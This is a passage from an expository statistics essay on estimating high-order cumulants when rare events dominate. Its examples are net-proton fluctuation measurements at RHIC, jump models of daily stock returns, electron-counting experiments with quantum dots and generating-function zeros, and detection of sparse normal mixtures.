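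The k-statistic k₆ estimates κ₆ without this bias for any number of bins. Dividing by an estimated κ₂ still introduces some bias, but it is much smaller.

The same reasoning gives a bias of about −1,950/n for κ₅/κ₁, which helps to check whether plug-in bias explains the published averages. The bias would need about 1,400 bins to bring κ₆/κ₂ down to zero at 10⁸ events, and about 1,500 to do the same to κ₅/κ₁ at 3×10⁶ events. These similar bin counts suggest that the averages follow the pattern of plug-in bias. But the bins correspond to counts of at most a few hundred charged particles, so there cannot be nearly that many bins. The bias has the right form but is several times too small, and the rest of the shortfall remains unexplained.

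A follow-up by some of the same physicists, *Several problems on the measured hyperorder cumulants of net-proton distributions* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), fits the smaller bias better. They simulated 30 samples of 100 million collisions of all kinds, roughly half of which belong to the top 40 per cent. The average κ₆/κ₂ was near 1, while the 2024 results imply a value below zero for that many events. The comparison is not decisive, because the average still has a standard error of somewhat under 1.

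Chen and colleagues also recommend calculating κ₆/κ₂ in each bin and averaging the ratios, instead of averaging κ₆ and κ₂ separately and then dividing. Over the top 40 per cent, this reduces the statistical error by 30 to 40 per cent, about as much as doubling the number of events would, but it does not remove the plug-in bias.

### Low values without bias

Suppose a laboratory uses k-statistics and analyses a million head-on events together, so that bias is negligible. About 62 per cent of such samples contain no event at 62 or above, and their ratios average about −10. The other samples contain at least one, and their ratios average about 18. The average over all samples is the correct value of 1, but the typical sample is in the lower group.

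Small samples from the constructed mixture behaved in the same way, but more extremely. In the present case, the rare draws come from the far tail of a single ordinary distribution, and the rest of the distribution adds a lot of noise. The standard deviation of κ₆/κ₂ over samples of a million events is about 41, so the ratio varies widely within both groups, and only slightly more than half of all samples give a negative ratio.

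Noise this large is enough to explain a negative estimate. Pandav and colleagues simulated net-proton numbers with a proton mean of 5.66 and an antiproton mean of 4.11, for which κ₆ is 9.77, without dividing the events into bins. One sample of 10⁵ events gave κ₆ = −117 and one of 10⁷ gave −2.2. Both are about one standard error below the true value. They estimated that 10 per cent accuracy requires 0.3 million events for κ₄ and 588 million for κ₆. The error formula gives a similar number for κ₄ but about 1.4 billion for κ₆.

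As in the constructed mixture, the asymmetry distorts an average more when the results are weighted by their error bars. Chen and colleagues simulated 50 samples of 10⁵ events, and the weighted average was lower than the plain one because the estimated error tends to rise with the measured ratio. The same happened when they combined the bins for collisions ranked between the top 10 and 20 per cent. The error-weighted results were well below 1, while averages weighted by the number of events scattered around 1. Using k-statistics would not prevent this bias.

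An unexpected value of a high cumulant can thus come from a few missing tail events as well as from a real component. One event per million from a separate source near 60 would raise κ₆/κ₂ by about 11, and wrongly discarding one ordinary event per million at 60 would lower it by the same amount.

A larger sample helps distinguish a real component from bias and chance, because the component's contribution settles at a fixed value while the other two shrink. It does not correct for a detector or selection rule that always loses the same fraction of tail events. To address that loss, experimenters can count the events above a threshold and compare the count with a specific model's prediction.

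### Comparison with the first-phase data

The first phase had the fewest events at the lowest energies. Chen's team simulated the top 40 per cent of collisions with 3, 6.6 and 20 million events at 7.7, 11.5 and 14.5 GeV. The average κ₅/κ₁ was between 0 and 1, and the average κ₆/κ₂ was negative and lowest at 7.7 GeV. Both agreed with the measurements within the errors. In the simulations, κ₆/κ₂ fell towards lower energy mainly because the samples were smaller, since samples of equal size gave similar averages at all three energies.

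The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the errors on the measured ratios were so large that many models would fit them. The simulated sample at 7.7 GeV was also too large. Aboona and colleagues list 3 million events at that energy, but only 1.2 million were in the top 40 per cent. A simulation with the correct number would give an even lower average.

STAR had already tested whether plug-in bias could explain the sign at 7.7 GeV. Aboona and colleagues repeated the calculation with k-statistics, and the ratio remained negative and agreed with the plug-in value within the errors. Bias alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though chance still could. They also drew random samples of various sizes from the 7.7 GeV data and again found negative ratios. This check is weaker because, like the bootstrap, it cannot add tail events that are missing from the data.

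Bias is an even less likely explanation for the negative ratio at 200 GeV, where the sample was hundreds of times larger.

### Did the ratios rise?

The 2024 paper predicted that both ratios would increase notably in the second phase, when STAR would have 10 to 20 times as many events. According to *Precision Measurement of (Net-)proton Number Fluctuations in Au+Au Collisions at RHIC*, the samples grew to 45 million events at 7.7 GeV, 110 million at 11.5 GeV and 178 million at 14.5 GeV.

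The forecast for κ₆/κ₂ was partly right. *Measurement of Fifth- and Sixth-Order Fluctuations of (Net-)proton Number* reports that the ratio now fluctuates around zero in the top 40 per cent of collisions and shows little or no significant dependence on energy, so the earlier fall towards lower energies has disappeared. STAR's calculated significance for finding negative ratios at more than half of the energies from 7.7 to 200 GeV dropped from 1.7 standard errors in the first phase to 0.2.

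The ratio κ₅/κ₁ fluctuated around zero in both phases, with no clear rise. Neither ratio has settled near 1, the value for independent Poisson counts, but real collisions need not reach it. For example, the total number of baryons is fixed, and this alone makes κ₆/κ₂ negative at low energies in some models without a phase transition.

The second-phase results also cannot show that bias or missing tail events caused the earlier negative values. They differ from the first-phase results by at most 1.7 standard errors, so noise could account for the change. The new ratios are compatible with both the negative values from lattice QCD and the positive values from UrQMD, even though the total error on κ₆/κ₂ at 19.6 GeV has fallen to a sixth of its first-phase value.

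## Jumps in daily stock returns

Heavy-ion physicists could check a doubtful cumulant by recording fifteen times as many events, but a stock market adds only about 252 trading days a year. A single day can account for most of the fourth moment of a sample spanning several decades. Economists have still tried to estimate the rate and size of price jumps from cumulants up to order 6.

### The jump model

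A daily return here is the logarithm of today's price divided by yesterday's. Press proposed in 1967 that returns combine ordinary normal movement with occasional jumps, and Merton, in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, used such a model in 1976 to price options. The usual interpretation is that routine news causes the normal movement and important news causes the jumps. The return on one day is

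X = m + σZ + J₁ + … + J_M

where Z is standard normal, the jumps J are independent with the same distribution, and their number M is a Poisson count with mean λ. On a day with exactly j jumps, the average of exp(t·(sum of the jumps)) is E[exp(tJ)] to the power j. Averaging over the Poisson count gives exp(λ(E[exp(tJ)] − 1)), which Ren (2013), in *Estimation and Testing of the Jump Component in Lévy Processes*, states in an equivalent form. The cumulant generating function of the return is therefore

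K(t) = mt + σ²t²/2 + λ(E[exp(tJ)] − 1)

and its derivatives at zero are

κ₂ = σ² + λ·E[J²]

κₙ = λ·E[Jⁿ] for every n from 3 up.

As with any Poisson count of rare events, the last line is exact at all orders.

*A Simplified Jump Process for Common Stock Returns* (Ball and Torous, 1983) simplifies the model by allowing at most one jump a day. The return then has a two-component mixture distribution with weight ε = λ, which nearly matches the original model when λ is small.

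Jumps in daily stock returns are less rare than the word suggests. In *Jump-diffusion models of German stock returns*, Beinert and Trautmann (1991) fitted the Poisson version to 7,501 daily returns of the DAX, the German share index, from 1961 to 1990. They used maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The fitted rate is 0.062 jumps a day, or about 16 a year. The jumps average close to zero with a standard deviation of 2.4 per cent, compared with 0.83 per cent for the ordinary movement. The small component is therefore wide and centred near the middle of the bulk. It supplies a third of the variance and all of the fourth cumulant, which corresponds to an excess kurtosis of 5.4. In separate five-year periods, the fitted rate ranges from 0.06 to 0.66 jumps a day.

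### Solving for the jumps

Press estimated the parameters by setting the model's cumulants equal to those of the sample. Beckers (1981), in *A Note on Estimating the Parameters of the Diffusion-Jump Model*, simplified the calculation by assuming that jumps have mean zero. If they are also normal, with variance s², then E[J⁴] = 3s⁴ and E[J⁶] = 15s⁶, and the second, fourth and sixth cumulants determine the rest:

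s² = κ₆/(5κ₄)

λ = 25κ₄³/(3κ₆²)

σ² = κ₂ − 5κ₄²/(3κ₆).

All three formulas give sensible results with true cumulants from this model, but may not with estimates. If the estimated κ₆ is too small, the last formula subtracts more than the whole variance and σ² is negative. If the estimates of κ₄ and κ₆ have opposite signs, the jump variance s² is negative. If the estimated κ₆ is close to zero, the jump rate is very large.

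Mongwe (2015), in *Analysis of Equity and Interest Rate Returns in South Africa*, tested these formulas on a thousand simulated samples, each containing one year (252 days) of daily returns. In one set-up, the true jump rate was 0.07 a day, and the jumps had a mean of 0.5 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 per cent. The table shows the most frequent estimate of the rate and the range covering 95 per cent of the estimates.

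| Method | Most frequent estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Matching cumulants | 0.002 | 0.0011 to 6.54 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.000 | 0 to 0.19 |
| Maximum likelihood, jump variance tied to σ² | 0.016 | 0.004 to 0.18 |
| Maximum likelihood, at most one jump a day | 0.057 | 0.014 to 0.18 |

The range for cumulant matching spans a factor of almost 6,000 because of sampling error. By the error formula for k-statistics, k₄ has a relative error of about 113 per cent in these samples, and k₆ has one of at least 160 per cent. The formula for λ cubes k₄ and squares k₆, which makes the error larger. The small nonzero mean of the jumps does not explain the range, since Beckers' formula gives a rate of 0.070 when applied to the exact cumulants of the simulated model.

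These errors are large because the jumps are normally distributed and so vary in size. A sample contains 18 jumps on average, which would allow a relative error of about 24 per cent if all jumps had the same size. With normal jumps, the relative error for the fourth cumulant is as large as if a sample contained only about 1.5 jumps of equal size on average, and for the sixth only 0.4.

The same scatter produces the negative variances. Jumps supply 29 per cent of the true variance in this set-up, so a sample with the correct κ₂ and κ₄ but less than 29 per cent of the true κ₆ gives a negative estimate of σ². A shortfall this large can easily occur by chance in a year of data.

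In a second set-up, with larger and more frequent jumps, the estimates of the annual σ² ranged from −0.061 to 0.071, while the true value was 0.04. Part of the error came from the assumption that jumps average zero, since the simulated jumps averaged 5 per cent. Under that assumption, even the exact cumulants would have given an estimate of 0.012. Mongwe did not use cumulant matching on the real South African data.

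A larger sample would reduce the scatter, but the estimate of the jump rate λ would still depend on the assumed distribution of jump sizes. For normal jumps, λ is 25/3 times κ₄³/κ₆². The factor is 1 if all jumps have the same size and are equally likely to go up or down, and 37.5 in the symmetric Kou model, where jump sizes are exponentially distributed in each direction. Cumulants that imply one jump a year under the equal-size assumption therefore imply 37.5 a year under the Kou model.

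Mejía Vega (2023), in *Do Changes in the Frequency of Data Affect the Accuracy of Estimation*, notes that matching cumulants gives explicit formulas, while maximum likelihood requires a numerical search and limits on the parameters. The limits are necessary because the likelihood has no maximum without them. If m equals one day's return and σ shrinks towards zero, the probability density at that return grows without bound, while the jump component keeps the density at the other days' returns above zero. Tying the jump variance to σ², as in the third row of the table, removes this problem.

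The one-jump version did best in the table, but it estimates the share of days with at least one jump rather than the jump rate. When the true rate was 0.3 jumps a day, it gave 0.256, which almost exactly matches the share of jump days, 1 − exp(−0.3), or 0.259. Beinert and Trautmann found that this version fits daily German returns much worse than the Poisson version when both assume a mean jump size of zero.

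### How much one day contributes

Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, measured how much of the sample fourth moment comes from the single largest day in 43 series of market prices. For 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, the expected share is about 0.006. The table gives some of the results, with kurtosis defined as the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, so a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The last two columns follow from Taleb's figures, assuming 252 trading days a year.

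| Series | Years | Kurtosis | Share of the largest day | Size of that day, in standard deviations | Kurtosis without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 46 | 160.3 | 0.94 | 36 | 12 |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 38.2 | 0.79 | 26 | 8.8 |
| Crude oil | 26 | 29.0 | 0.79 | 20 | 6.9 |
| Nikkei | 23 | 52.6 | 0.72 | 22 | 17 |
| FTSE | 25 | 15.2 | 0.54 | 15 | 7.5 |
| DAX | 18 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 9 | 6.6 |
| CAC 40 | 20 | 6.5 | 0.05 | 6 | 6.3 |
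| Wheat | 49 | 5.6 | 0.02 | 6 | 5.5 |

The largest daily move in the S&P 500 series, the crash of October 1987, accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variance but 79 per cent of the fourth moment. Without it, the kurtosis falls from 38 to about 9. Taleb concludes that most of the kurtosis comes from a few observations and that conventional methods cannot estimate it. This is true of the series at the top of the table, but those series are not typical. The largest move accounts for more than half of the fourth moment in 7 of the 43 series, and for less than a tenth in 19.

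Beckers' formulas give a peculiar answer for a series like silver. If one day of size x supplies nearly all of both cumulants, κ₄ is about x⁴/N and κ₆ about x⁶/N. The size cancels from the formula for λ, leaving 25/(3N). The fit therefore represents one extreme day as about eight jumps over the whole sample, whose sizes have a standard deviation of 0.45x, regardless of the market or the length of the series.

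Maximum likelihood has the opposite weakness. It fits the frequent moderate jumps because they make up most of the unusual days. In the DAX fit, returns on jump days have a standard deviation 2.5 times that of all days together, so a return like that of the S&P crash would be about ten standard deviations from the mean even among jump days. A model with frequent, normally distributed jumps almost never produces such a return.

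### A ceiling on sample kurtosis

The length of a series also puts a hard limit on the kurtosis it can display. Take N returns, subtract their average and rescale them so that their squares add up to N. Suppose that the largest deviation is M. The other N − 1 deviations must add up to −M, and the smallest sum of squares with which they can do so is M²/(N − 1), when they are all equal. So

M² + M²/(N − 1) ≤ N

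which means that M² is at most N − 1. With the sum of squares fixed, the fourth powers add up to the most when a single deviation is as large as possible. The others are then all −1/√(N − 1), and the average fourth power is

[(N − 1)² + 1/(N − 1)]/N = N − 2 + 1/(N − 1).

A sample of N draws cannot have a higher kurtosis, whatever distribution it comes from. Using unbiased estimates of the cumulants hardly changes this limit, since k₄/k₂² cannot exceed N.

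The true kurtosis has no such limit. If the bulk is very tight compared with the offset, the distribution has practically two values, and its kurtosis is

1/(ε(1 − ε)) − 3

or roughly 1/ε. With ε = 1/N this expression equals the ceiling exactly, because a sample with one rare draw has the same proportions as a component of weight 1/N. A component that appears on one trading day in 20,000, about once in 80 years, could give a true kurtosis of nearly 20,000. Ten years of data could not show more than 2,518, even if they happened to include the rare day.

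The ceiling is tight only when the component supplies most of the variance, and the 1987 crash supplied far less. The S&P series has a measured kurtosis of 38, while its ceiling is about 14,100. Even the most extreme series in Taleb's table, a 17-year record of British short-term interest rate futures, has a kurtosis of 852 and a ceiling of about 4,280. For stock indexes, the practical limit is the number of extreme days in the record.

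### A separate component or a heavy tail

Crashes may belong to a separate class of days, with their own causes and a fixed small probability. The fourth cumulant then has a definite value, λ·E[J⁴], which we could estimate accurately from a long enough record. But one crash in 56 years is too few to estimate the probability precisely. A 95 per cent interval for the expected number of crashes in that period runs from 0.025 to 5.6, or from one crash every 2,200 years to one every ten years.

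Alternatively, the crash may be the largest draw so far from a single heavy-tailed distribution. In Mandelbrot's 1963 paper *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, the probability of a price change larger than x falls as x^(−α). The variance is infinite if α is between 1 and 2, and the fourth cumulant does not exist for any α below 4. Beckers noted in 1981 that none of the proposed models, including Mandelbrot's and the jump model, had gained general acceptance.

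A power-law tail makes dominance by one day fairly ordinary. If α is below 4 and the days are independent, the sum of fourth powers in a long series is on average 4/(4 − α) times its largest term, however long the series becomes. The chance that the largest day supplies more than a share q of the sum, for q of at least one half, is

[sin(πa)/(πa)]·[(1 − q)/q]ᵃ, with a = α/4.

For α = 3, this gives a 30 per cent chance of a share above one half, an 11 per cent chance of one above the S&P's 0.79, and a 4 per cent chance of one above silver's 0.94. The S&P crash therefore doesn't prove that there is a separate component. But the same exponent fits Taleb's full table badly. It implies that about 13 of the 43 series should have a share above one half and only two or three should have a share below a tenth. The actual numbers are 7 and 19, so many of the series probably have thinner tails than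 α = 3 implies. The comparison is rough because markets move together and volatile days cluster.

Kurtosis over longer periods does not distinguish the two explanations either. In the S&P series it falls from 38.2 for daily returns to 7.7 for 10-day returns and 5.1 for 66-day returns. Taleb sees no sign in his data that returns become normal when added up. This fits wheat and gold, whose kurtosis rises, better than it fits the S&P. The S&P's drop from daily to 10-day returns is mostly the usual effect of adding returns in groups of ten, which is the same whether the dominant day came from a component or from a tail.

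Days with intermediate-sized returns are more informative. A power law with α = 3 implies 8 times as many days with returns beyond 12 standard deviations as beyond 24, and 64 times as many beyond 6 as beyond 24. A separate component far from the bulk would instead leave a gap at intermediate sizes. One crash cannot establish a gap, but many crashes of similar size, with almost no returns of intermediate size, would be hard to reconcile with a smooth tail.

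A longer record would also help. With α = 3, the sample kurtosis roughly doubles each time the record becomes ten times longer, whereas with a component it levels off once the sample contains many of the rare days. At one crash every 56 years, recording a hundred would take 5,600 years. Pooling many markets is quicker, but a worldwide crash hits most of them at once, so they provide less information than the same number of independent records.

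Prices within the day can show whether a large fall was a sudden jump or a series of smaller moves. Mongwe applied a test by Lee and Mykland that compares each return with the volatility just before it. The test works best on 15-minute data. In Lee and Mykland's simulations, it found only 2.6 per cent of the jumps in daily returns. Finding a jump does not establish how jump sizes are distributed. If the sizes have a power-law tail with α below 4, both explanations hold and E[J⁴] is infinite.

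The volatility σ also changes over time, which can produce a heavy tail without any jumps. A fall of 26 long-run standard deviations is much less extreme if the market was already several times more volatile than usual that week. *Stock Market Crash Risk, 1926–2006* (2008) therefore estimates the hidden volatility with the rest of the model, updating it as each return arrives. Bégin and Boudreault (2025), in *A Simulation and Empirical Study of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, examine how maximum likelihood behaves in models that combine jumps with changing volatility. In such models, two equal falls can have different probabilities of being jumps, because the probability also depends on the volatility at the time.

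## Electron counting and the behaviour of very high orders

Physicists can count individual electrons passing through a small electronic device, which can pass hundreds a second, so they collect data much faster than a stock market produces daily returns. They have used such counts to estimate cumulants up to order 20. At these orders κₙ oscillates between positive and negative values as n increases, and the oscillations eventually grow faster than Δⁿ for any fixed Δ.

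### Electrons through a quantum dot

In *Universal oscillations in counting statistics*, Flindt, Fricke and colleagues (2009) sent electrons through a quantum dot, a region of semiconductor so small that the charge of one extra electron keeps the next one out. Electrons entered from one side at a rate of 1,460 per second when the dot was empty, and left on the other side at a rate of 2,970 per second when it was full. A narrow channel beside the dot carried a separate current, which dropped whenever an electron was on the dot. Each time that current recovered, one electron had left the dot.

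The team counted about 670,000 electrons in 770 seconds. They cut the record into segments of equal length, counted the electrons in each, and calculated the cumulants of these counts up to order 15. They repeated this for other segment lengths, up to about 2 milliseconds.

The high cumulants oscillated as the segments became longer, with more and larger oscillations at higher orders. A model with two tunnelling rates and a detector of limited speed reproduced all 15 cumulants. For orders 10 and above, the results were accurate only for segments shorter than about 1 millisecond, because the number of electrons was limited.

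The same laboratory extended the measurement to order 20 with 853,181 tunnelling events. *High cumulants in the counting statistics measured for a quantum dot* (Fricke, Hohls and colleagues, 2010) reports oscillations that reach 16 at order 10, about 10,000 at order 15 and more than 40 million at order 20. In *High-order cumulants in the counting statistics of asymmetric quantum dots* (Fricke, Hohls and colleagues, 2010), they fixed the segment length in units of the entry rate and varied the ratio of the two tunnelling rates instead, with about a million events per setting. The cumulants oscillated again. When one barrier was much harder to cross than the other, every cumulant approached the mean, as for a Poisson count.

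### Zeros of the generating function

Flindt and colleagues explain the oscillations using Darboux's theorem. By this theorem, the high derivatives of a function at the origin depend mainly on its nearest singularities, the points where it stops being smooth. These points can be complex numbers, with a distance |t| from the origin and an angle arg t.

The function here is K(t) = log M(t), and a logarithm is singular where its argument is zero. For real t, M(t) is an average of positive numbers and can't be zero, but for complex t it can. A zero at t₀ contributes the term log(1 − t/t₀) to K(t). The n-th derivative of this term at t = 0 is

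−(n − 1)!/t₀ⁿ.

The factorial produces the rapid growth. Since M(t) is real for real t, complex zeros come in mirror-image pairs, and the two members of a pair together contribute

−2(n − 1)!·|t₀|⁻ⁿ·cos(n·arg t₀).

The cosine changes sign as n increases, and also when a change in the segment length or the tunnelling rates moves the zero. More distant zeros matter less at higher orders, because |t₀|ⁿ is in the denominator. The generating function of a single Poisson count has no zeros, and the count's cumulants are the same at every order.

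With the fitted rates and a perfect detector, the nearest zeros for half-millisecond segments lie at about 0.61 ± iπ. The pair formula, divided by the mean count, gives oscillations as the segment length varies, of at most about 14 at order 10, 9,400 at order 15 and 40 million at order 20. These are close to the measured values.

### The zeros of a small component

For a small component that is a shifted copy of the bulk, the relevant factor of M(t) is 1 − ε + ε·exp(Δt). It is zero when exp(Δt) = −(1 − ε)/ε, and the nearest solutions are

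t₀ = [ln((1 − ε)/ε) ± iπ]/Δ.

A normal bulk has no zeros or other singularities of its own. At high orders the whole cumulant is therefore

κₙ ≈ −2(n − 1)!·|t₀|⁻ⁿ·cos(n·arg t₀).

For ε = 0.001, |t₀| is 7.59/Δ and the angle is 24.5 degrees. The table gives the component's contribution as a multiple of ε·Δⁿ, so under the simple rule the value in every row would be 1.

| Order | Exact contribution | Nearest pair of zeros alone |
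|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.494 |
| 6 | 0.969 | 1.052 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.883 |
| 10 | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| 11 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| 12 | −0.878 | −0.874 |
| 14 | −5.67 | −5.66 |
| 16 | −18.5 | −18.5 |

The contribution is positive through order 11, negative from order 12 to order 18, and positive again at order 19, where it is about 62 times ε·Δⁿ. The rule is accurate at low orders and the pair formula at high orders. At order 4, the more distant zeros supply half of the contribution, and at order 3 the nearest pair alone gives the wrong sign. The break in the proton pattern at order 10 is the first such sign change for a weight of 0.0033.

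The zeros also clarify the earlier comparison with an exponential bulk. That bulk, with a standard deviation of 1, has a singularity at t = 1, where its M(t) becomes infinite. A component at Δ = 10 has its nearest zeros at a distance of 0.97 if ε is 10⁻⁴, and 1.19 if ε is 10⁻⁵. At very high orders, the component's contribution to the cumulants therefore outgrows the bulk's if ε is 10⁻⁴, except near its sign changes, but keeps shrinking relative to the bulk's if ε is 10⁻⁵.

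### From four cumulants back to the weight and offset

Flindt and Garrahan (2012), in *Trajectory phase transitions, Lee–Yang zeros, and high-order cumulants in full counting statistics*, show how to find the nearest pair of zeros from four consecutive cumulants. Write cₙ for κₙ/(n − 1)!. If one pair dominates, the pair formula implies

|t₀|²·cₙ₊₁ = 2·Re(t₀)·cₙ − cₙ₋₁

where Re(t₀) is the real part of t₀. Four consecutive cumulants provide two such equations, enough to solve for |t₀|² and Re(t₀), and these determine the imaginary part Im(t₀) up to its sign. For a shifted component with positive Δ, taking the positive value, the rest follows from

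Δ = π/Im(t₀) and ln((1 − ε)/ε) = Δ·Re(t₀).

The method needs high orders to be accurate. For a mixture with ε = 0.001 and Δ = 10, exact cumulants of orders 8 to 11 give an offset of 9.3 and a weight of 0.0017, while orders 12 to 15 give 9.98 and 0.00096. The method is roundabout when the bulk is normal, because the ratio of κ₄ to κ₃ already gives an offset of 9.96 and a weight of 0.00101. It is more useful when the bulk contributes substantially at low orders but has no singularity near the origin, as with a Poisson bulk.

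The method finds zeros regardless of their cause, so physicists mostly use it to study phase transitions. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang showed in 1952 that a transition occurs where such zeros approach a real value of a control parameter as the system grows. *Phase transition properties via partition function zeros* (2025) applies the cumulant method to a simulated magnet and warns that high-order cumulants are hard to handle numerically because they tend to vanish rapidly or become very large.

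### A device with a quiet and an active phase

Brandner, Maisi and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental Determination of Dynamical Lee-Yang Zeros*, extracted zeros from measured cumulants. Their device was a small metal island connected to two superconductors. They counted Andreev events, in which two electrons on the island become a bound pair in a superconductor, or the reverse. The island is in an active phase, with 615 of these events per second, when it holds one electron too many or too few, and otherwise in a quiet phase with none.

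The island studied in *Full Counting Statistics of Andreev Tunneling* (Maisi, Kambly and colleagues, 2013) is closer to the case of a small component than the quantum dot is. The experiment recorded about 640,000 events. The measured rates imply that the island is active about 9 per cent of the time, in bursts averaging 2.4 events, so the record contains roughly 260,000 visits to the active phase.

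From the cumulants of orders 4 to 7, Brandner and colleagues located the nearest pair of zeros for segments of 1 to 35 milliseconds. Using higher orders did not change the result. For longer segments, other zeros came too close for the method to work. They plotted the positions against inverse segment length and extended a straight line to infinitely long segments, which gave 0.23 ± 0.15i in the variable t. (They use s = −t, so their real part is negative.) Because this limit is not a real number, the device has no sharp transition between its phases.

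The limit also predicts the probabilities of unusually high or low activity over long periods. The prediction agreed well with the distribution measured over 3 seconds, after a small vertical shift to correct for an offset that the theory omits. But the extrapolation is rough. With the rates of Maisi and colleagues, their two-phase model gives a limit of about 0.33 ± 0.18i. In that model the zeros eventually approach their limit faster than linearly in inverse time, which could explain why the extrapolated points lie too close to the origin.

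### When a sign change means something

Sign changes in ordinary cumulants are common and say little about a device. Factorial cumulants, which use the variable s = exp(t), are more informative. If every electron crosses independently, each with its own probability pⱼ, then

Cₙ = (−1)ⁿ⁻¹·(n − 1)!·Σ pⱼⁿ

and the signs strictly alternate. The zeros in s are then all real and negative. Kambly, Flindt and Büttiker (2010), in *Factorial cumulants reveal interactions in counting statistics*, showed that interactions between electrons can move the zeros off this line and that high-order factorial cumulants can detect the move.

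In an October 2026 experiment, Zöllner, Mannel and colleagues observed the effect at low orders, as reported in *Observation of correlations beyond the single-particle picture in fermionic counting statistics*. They used a quantum dot that glows under a laser when empty and goes dark when an electron enters. They recorded between 100,000 and a million events at each of six magnetic fields and calculated factorial cumulants of orders 2 to 4. The alternating pattern held at 0 and 10 tesla but broke at 0.5, 2 and 3.25 tesla, in good agreement with a model that includes the electron's spin. They conclude that no set of independent crossings can produce these counts.

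At 6 tesla C₄ also changed sign, which the model did not predict. The team attributes the sign change to an unexplained instability that made the dot switch between two kinds of behaviour about every 100 milliseconds. Segments much shorter than that would come mostly from one behaviour or the other, so an instrumental fault can create a real mixture in the data.

The 2009 quantum dot has only two states, empty and full. Zöllner and colleagues prove that any such device obeys the alternating rule, whatever its two rates are. The dot's ordinary cumulants still oscillated, so the oscillations were not evidence of a more complicated system.

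### Which segments set order 15

A million events were enough to measure the cumulant of order 15, even though the variance of the estimate involves the cumulant of order 30, because common segments determine the nearest zeros of M(t). The table shows this for half-millisecond segments, again with the fitted rates and a perfect detector. The last column gives each count's contribution to M(t) at its nearest zero, where exp(t) is −1.85. The contributions add up to zero, apart from rounding.

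| Electrons in the segment | Probability | Expected segments in 770 seconds | Contribution to M(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.3 per cent | 867,000 | 0.563 |
| 1 | 38.6 per cent | 595,000 | −0.714 |
| 2 | 4.8 per cent | 74,000 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.22 per cent | 3,500 | −0.014 |
| 4 | 0.005 per cent | 82 | 0.0006 |

The position of the zero depends almost entirely on segments with at most two electrons. Segments with five electrons should occur about once in the whole record, and leaving them out changes κ₁₅ by about 300, compared with oscillations of up to 4,600. In longer segments, larger and rarer counts matter more, and other zeros move closer to the origin.

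Flindt and colleagues estimated their error bars by simulating records with the fitted rates, much as Bzdak and Koch proposed for the proton counts. For the order-20 data, Fricke and colleagues instead compared the first half of the record with the second. Like the bootstrap, this comparison cannot detect a rare component that never appears in the record.

In the earlier mixture with ε = 0.0001 and Δ = 10, by comparison, the nearest zeros are at t = 0.92 ± 0.31i. There the bulk contributes 0.9999 to the factor 1 − ε + ε·exp(Δt), and the rare component contributes −0.9999. A sample with no draws from the rare component lacks the second term, so its cumulants do not reflect these zeros at any order.

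Even a sample from a normal distribution produces oscillating cumulants. For N draws from a standard normal distribution, the sampling noise in the average of exp(tX) becomes as large as the average at a distance of about √(ln N) from the origin in the complex t-plane. With 10,000 draws, this distance is about 3, and the sample's generating function has zeros from about that distance outwards. The plug-in cumulants therefore grow factorially and change sign, although the true cumulants above order 2 are all zero.

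A sample with a single rare draw is more misleading. Among 1,000 draws, that draw has weight 0.001, so the plug-in cumulants approximately follow the table for ε = 0.001 and first change sign at order 12, instead of order 15 as in the true distribution. Solving for the zeros would give that draw's position and a weight of 1/N, ten times the true weight. The k-statistics of the same sample show no sign change, apart from noise from the bulk. They stay near Δⁿ/N because the negative terms in bₙ(ε) begin with ε², and the unbiased estimate of ε² is zero when there is only one rare draw.

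## Detecting a sparse shifted component in normal noise

Estimating a high-order cumulant to within 10 per cent takes at least a hundred draws from the rare component. Detecting the component can take far fewer, since a single draw at 10 rules out a standard normal distribution. But if the component overlaps the bulk, thousands of rare draws may go unnoticed. For a normal bulk, statisticians know almost exactly how rare and how close a component can be before every test fails.

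The problem comes from Ingster (1998), in *Some problems of hypothesis testing leading to infinitely divisible distributions*, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, made it widely known. Either all N draws come from a standard normal distribution, or a share ε of them comes from a normal distribution with the same spread centred on r. As the sample grows, the component becomes rarer and moves slowly outwards:

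ε = N^(−β) and r = √(2ρ ln N).

The exponent β measures rarity and ρ measures strength. (Donoho and Jin write r for the strength and μ for the offset.) The largest of N standard normal draws is roughly √(2 ln N), so a component with ρ = 1 is centered near the largest draw from the bulk. The hard cases have ρ below 1 and β between 1/2 and 1. The expected number of rare draws, N^(1−β), then grows with N, but most of these draws are smaller than the largest draws from the bulk.

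Donoho and Jin suggest applications such as covert radio communication, where a few unknown frequencies carry slightly more power than the background. Detection is called reliable if the chances of a false alarm and of a miss both tend to zero as N grows.

### The signal at each order

The bulk is completely known here, so we can average the Hermite polynomial of degree n over the sample instead of computing a k-statistic. In the mixture this average has an expected value of exactly ε·rⁿ. Without the small component its expected value is 0 and its variance is n!/N, the same bulk noise as for the k-statistics. The signal-to-noise ratio at order n is therefore

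√N·ε·rⁿ/√(n!).

For N = 10⁶, β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.2, the weight is 0.00025, the offset is 2.35, and the sample contains about 251 rare draws.

| Order | Signal-to-noise at this order | All orders up to this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.87 |
| 6 | 1.58 | 3.28 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 3.92 |
| All | | 3.97 |

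The fifth-order cumulant gives the strongest signal, but 1.65 is still weak. With a threshold that gives false alarms in 5 per cent of pure normal samples, it detects the component only about half the time.

More data do not help at a fixed order when β > 1/2. The factor √N·ε equals N^(1/2−β), which shrinks as a power of N, while rⁿ grows only as a power of ln N. The ratio therefore tends to zero at every fixed order, as does the combined ratio for any fixed list of orders. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, accordingly write that most tests based on sample moments have no power in this range.

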